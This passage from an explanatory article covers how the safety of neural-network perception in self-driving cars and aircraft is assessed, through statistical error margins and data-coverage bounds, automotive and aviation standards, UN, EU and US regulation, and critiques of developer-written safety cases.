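How much this matters depends on what the engineers are testing. A planner works from a list of objects, so they can test it thoroughly without rendering any images. The school-bus fault was in planning, since Waymo says its cars had already detected the buses. To test a detector, engineers can add simulated rain to real scans, as Delecki and colleagues did, which requires less simulation than building the whole scene. Fully simulated images are most useful for finding failures that engineers can then check with a real camera.

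To justify more trust than that, a team could film real streets, rebuild them in the simulator and compare the detector's output on each real image with its output on the simulated version. Equal miss rates would not be enough, because the detector could miss 2% of pedestrians in both sets but not the same ones. The simulator would then predict the overall miss rate correctly but be a poor guide to which pedestrians the detector would miss on real streets.

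### Error margins from data

Conformal prediction, the method behind some of the statistical margins for runway detectors, turns a sample of past errors into a guarantee about the next one. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers run it on n labelled images that it has not trained on, record the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a guarantee of 1 − α, they take as their margin q the error at position

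(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 images and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the system reports an estimate of 24 metres as a range of 22.8 to 25.2 metres.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest and the margin covers it. This holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed, so the argument applies even to networks far too large for any verifier.

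The guarantee depends on the new image being interchangeable with the old ones. Suppose nine tenths of the sample are daylight images, where the margin covers 98% of errors, and the rest are night images, where it covers 18%. Average coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but a car driving at night gets only 18%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to images drawn from the original mixture. A new camera, a new city or a first snowfall can reduce coverage in the same way, while the reported margin stays at 1.2 metres.

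Ten thousand frames from ten drives contain much less information than one frame from each of ten thousand drives, because successive frames are so alike. Very high guarantees also require many examples. For a margin that fails at most once in a million images, the formula requires at least 999,999. With fewer, the position it specifies lies beyond the end of the list, and the only valid margin is infinite.

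A margin on distance also doesn't help with a pedestrian the detector has missed, because there is no distance estimate to add the margin to. Engineers can use similar methods to limit misses, setting the confidence threshold low enough to keep the expected share of missed pedestrians under a limit, but this again holds only for images like those in the sample.

Statistical methods can partly correct for changing conditions. If engineers know how the new mixture of conditions differs from the old one, they can give the night images more weight and recalculate the margin. Other methods widen the margin whenever recent errors have been too large, but they need the correct answer soon after each prediction. A car can sometimes get that answer by driving closer and measuring again, but it can't do this for a pedestrian it never detected.

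## What do standards and regulators require of learned perception?

The main standards and regulations for cars and aircraft require developers to follow a careful process, test the system and argue that it is safe. None of them requires a formal proof about a neural network, and they mostly leave the developer and an assessor to agree on how much evidence is enough. Industry committees write the standards, which bind a company only if a law or contract refers to them.

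### Four standards for cars

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, engineers first rate each hazard. As Borg and colleagues explain, they judge how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether the driver could prevent it. These ratings give an integrity level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous checks. Suppose a car could fail to brake for pedestrians in city traffic. The harm could be fatal and cars often drive near pedestrians, so the level is D if few drivers could react in time and C if most could. A driverless taxi has no driver to react, so the level is D.

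The integrity level determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software, for instance by inspecting the code and measuring which branches the tests have run. Neither check reveals much about a neural network, and Borg and colleagues concluded in 2019 that some of ISO 26262's requirements can't apply to learned software. For software units at levels C and D, the standard's 2018 edition recommends formal verification but doesn't require it. An engineer could use it to prove that a controller always commands full braking below a set distance, but it is of little help with a detector that has no specification.

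ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by insufficiencies rather than malfunctions, such as when a detector works as built but still misses a pedestrian. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Low sun that blinds the camera is a known hazardous scenario. Engineers can improve the camera, add a radar or restrict the operational design domain (ODD), and then test the result. A person carrying a mattress may be an unknown hazardous scenario until a test drive or a crash reveals the problem. Developers have to reduce both the known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

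Evidence about unknown scenarios can only be indirect. One rough method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of kinds of hazardous situation seen exactly once. If 20 kinds each occurred only once in 10,000 hours of test driving, the cars will probably keep encountering new kinds about once every 500 hours. The estimate assumes that future roads resemble the test roads, and it doesn't predict how dangerous the next new kind will be.

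ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, then specify, collect, label and check the data as carefully as they would design a part. They must also argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, but the document sets no maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector.

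UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, covers the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address, and a developer who leaves one out must justify the omission. The developer may use proofs, simulations or road data, as long as the argument is coherent, and must also check the argument's assumptions after release. For example, if the case assumes that the detector loses a nearby pedestrian for half a second at most once in a million kilometres, the developer should measure how often that happens.

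### A careful driver as the yardstick

The United Nations forum that adopted rules for driverless systems in June 2026 considered two versions, because countries regulate cars in two ways. One version is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale and accepts approvals granted elsewhere. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries that write their own rules, such as the United States. This regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing on the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

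The central principle of the January draft of the UN regulation on automated driving systems is that the system must be free from "unreasonable safety risk" and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The draft sets no numerical threshold for either condition. To meet them, manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, present a safety case and keep monitoring their vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

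They also need a safety management system, the company's organisation for finding and fixing hazards. It covers, for example, who can stop a software release and how near-miss reports reach the engineers. UN News (2026) reports that auditors will examine this system and that simulators must meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Draft guidance adds explanations and examples but no further obligations.

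The version for approval authorities should take effect in early 2027, since UN vehicle regulations normally enter into force about half a year after the vote. The EU's type-approval law incorporates regulations of this kind (European Commission, 2025). Under the EU's own 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, an authority examines the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software beforehand. If NHTSA later finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, although companies usually recall vehicles voluntarily first. States can restrict where the cars drive, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. European authorities also test for "unreasonable risk", but they judge it from an argument about how the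 vehicle will behave, whereas NHTSA usually judges it after something has gone wrong on the road.

### From "unreasonable risk" to a missed pedestrian

The 2022 European regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it also leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by driving alone. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, at an average of 25 mph, come to about 11 million hours.

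A manufacturer therefore has to build the claim from smaller ones. The table sketches how it might do this for pedestrians.

| Claim | Evidence an assessor might accept | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle causes at most one death per 10 million hours | Accident statistics for similar transport | Which roads and drivers are comparable |
| Missed pedestrians cause at most a tenth of those deaths | A hazard analysis | Whether the list of hazards is complete, and how to share out the risk |
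| Perception fails dangerously in at most one encounter in 100 million | Braking calculations and simulations of the tracker and planner | How often encounters occur and how long a gap is dangerous |
| The detectors achieve that rate | Labelled recordings and an argument that the sensors fail independently | Whether the recordings resemble future roads, and whether the sensors share weaknesses |
| The other claims stay true after release | Incident reports and monitoring | How bad a result must be before the company acts |

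The one-in-100-million figure is based on the assumption that the car meets one pedestrian an hour whom it would kill if it didn't react. Testing directly whether the car achieves this rate would take 300 million such encounters without a failure. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and fail independently, the two together reach the target. Engineers could then support the claim with about 30,000 failure-free encounters per sensor.

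That saving depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in a million, a common cause such as dense smoke makes both sensors fail. The combined failure rate would be about 100 times the limit, yet a test with 30,000 encounters would have only a 3% chance of including such a case. An assessor can ask why the developer believes the sensors are independent and demand tests in smoke, but no calculation in the safety case can show that the developer thought of every common cause.

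Some assessments don't examine individual perception components. Mobileye (2026), which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, reports on its blog that TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, formally recommended the company's safety management system in March 2026. The recommendation is useful evidence about how the company handles hazards, but it doesn't establish how often a particular detector misses a pedestrian.

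### Aviation wants to know where each requirement went

Aviation also rates software by the harm it could cause, but its letters run in the opposite order. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires engineers to trace requirements to code and back, which exposes functions that no requirement calls for. Under a supplement, DO-333, a formal proof can replace some tests, so formal methods already have an accepted role wherever there is a requirement to prove.

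A learned detector can't be traced to requirements in this way, because nobody chose any single weight to meet a requirement. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, therefore lists traceability objectives as "irrelevant". He still has to work out how to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour, which is a harder problem.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with *learning assurance*, an approach that changes what engineers must trace. Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the records should show how each version of the model was produced, from the collection of raw data to the final weights. If the detector misses a snow-covered runway, investigators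 can then check whether the training data included any. The records help investigators after a failure, but they don't guarantee that the detector will interpret the next image correctly.

EASA's guidance also requires developers to document every conversion between the trained model and the one in the aircraft, and to show that it doesn't make the model worse. If they change the hardware or software the model runs on, they have to work out which evidence is still valid. These requirements would catch many of the problems with rounding and the order of arithmetic that can invalidate a proof.

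Developers must show that the model is robust to noise and small changes in its input, which is close to what a verifier proves. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of networks among the methods being explored as acceptable evidence. A proof like the one in the runway study could support a claim of robustness, but it would be only one part of a much longer argument.

### How much data is enough?

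EASA's guidance requires data that are complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation told an industry panel that developers have to prove that the data represent the weather, lighting, geometry and everything else that defines the aircraft's surroundings. He called this hard but manageable "with rigor and documentation" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

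An applicant can apply situation coverage to its data by counting the images for each distance band, viewing angle, time of day and runway surface, and collecting more where there are too few. It also checks a sample of the labels and sets aside test images that the developers haven't used for training.

EASA's objectives also call for a quantifiable bound on how well the model generalises, meaning how much worse it could do on new images than on the test set. A simple bound of this kind, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to any network. With n independent test images, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most

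e^(−2nε²).

Engineers need about 15,000 images to be 95% confident that the gap is no more than one percentage point. But the bound applies to the average over all conditions, and a detector with a good average can still fail at dusk in the rain. If engineers divide eight conditions into three bands each, there are 6,561 combinations, and bounding the gap separately for each would take about 98 million images.

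Developers have to merge combinations of conditions, for instance by treating all wet runways at dusk as one group. This step requires the most judgement, because merging is justified only if the network behaves similarly across the group, and nobody can tell from the weights whether it does. Developers also use judgement in choosing which conditions to consider. An assessor might notice that no image shows fresh snow, but could just as easily overlook the gap, as the developer did.

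Regulators give little help with these choices. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines cover which tools and methods to use to meet the objectives. MLEAP, a two-year research project funded by EASA, offers a grid for selecting methods of checking data. In advice to Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking how an applicant selected and labelled its data and whether validation covers abnormal and edge cases. These are sensible questions, but an authority still has to decide which answers are good enough.

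### What aviation has approved so far

Most of aviation's rules for learned systems are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In June, EASA released draft guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Until the rules are final, the agency sets special conditions for individual projects.

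The joint aviation standard from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. It received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

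Its first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also stop at level C, so developers can't use it for components that the hazard assessment places at level A or B. EASA won't initially accept learned components at those levels either. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the requirements for a component aren't relaxed just because it is part of a larger system. A network therefore has no standard route to approval if its undetected error could cause an airliner to fly into the ground.

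The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. Its main example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and Evans reports that the company worked with the FAA for over a year to test the certification path. They agreed on how Collins could show compliance. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computation, so engineers presumably had correct answers to compare it with. Like the ACAS Xu networks, it avoids the problem of defining what an image shows.

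Learned perception is further behind in certification. Daedalean has developed a camera system that spots other aircraft and alerts the pilot. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* reported that the company was seeking approval at level C, had completed two of four audits and expected certification by the end of the year. In October 2025, the US pilots' association AOPA wrote that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced approval of the system since. Meanwhile, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers using detectors that no federal agency had approved.

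### Who sets the bar?

The practical case for relying on process and argument is strong. A regulator writing a complete pass/fail test for pedestrian detection would face the same specification problem as a developer, with less knowledge of the system. Simpler functions do have fixed tests. UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking, for example, uses a child-sized dummy that crosses the road at 5 km/h. This test is objective and easy to repeat, but a car could pass it with a detector that misses people in work clothes, as SMIRK's safety cage did. A safety case can include proofs, simulations, road data and the second sensor, and it can change when the technology does.

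Conventional avionics software also offers some support for standards that focus on how engineers develop and check software, since it is held to such standards and coding errors have rarely brought down airliners. But those standards depend on good requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software broadly did what its designers had specified, and that design let one faulty sensor make the software push the nose down repeatedly. Tracing every line of code to a requirement doesn't help much when the requirement is wrong, and for learned perception the requirement is the weakest part.

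Critics object that developers are effectively assessing their own work. The manufacturer usually proposes the ODD, the list of hazards, the acceptable crash rate, the error measure and the test data. Each choice may look reasonable to an assessor who has no competitor's case to compare it with. Outsiders know about SMIRK's borrowed 93% figure and loosened test limit only because the team published everything.

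Independent review does not guarantee that a safety case is sound. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Its safety case had been reviewed by outsiders, but a public inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed serious fire risks, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe. People preparing a safety case for a learned detector could easily make the same mistake if vehicles using it had driven millions of miles without a serious crash.

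The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed model. It expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Verifiers can sometimes put a bound on that change in output. The applicant would still propose the limits, but an assessor could at least check the model against them.

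The FAA has also explored safety arguments that don't follow a prescribed process. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues used an approach called Overarching Properties to examine the safety of an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. An applicant must argue that the written requirements capture what the system should do, that the system meets them, and that anything else it does is harmless. The first argument makes the specification problem explicit, so a reviewer can challenge it, but the approach doesn't supply the missing definition.

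Aviation and road rules differ most in how much harm they let a flawed safety case do. Aviation limits that harm by keeping learned components at level C or below for now, while road rules set no comparable limit. A driverless taxi's detector can be the only component that identifies a pedestrian in its path, a function that would rate level D, the strictest, under ISO 26262.
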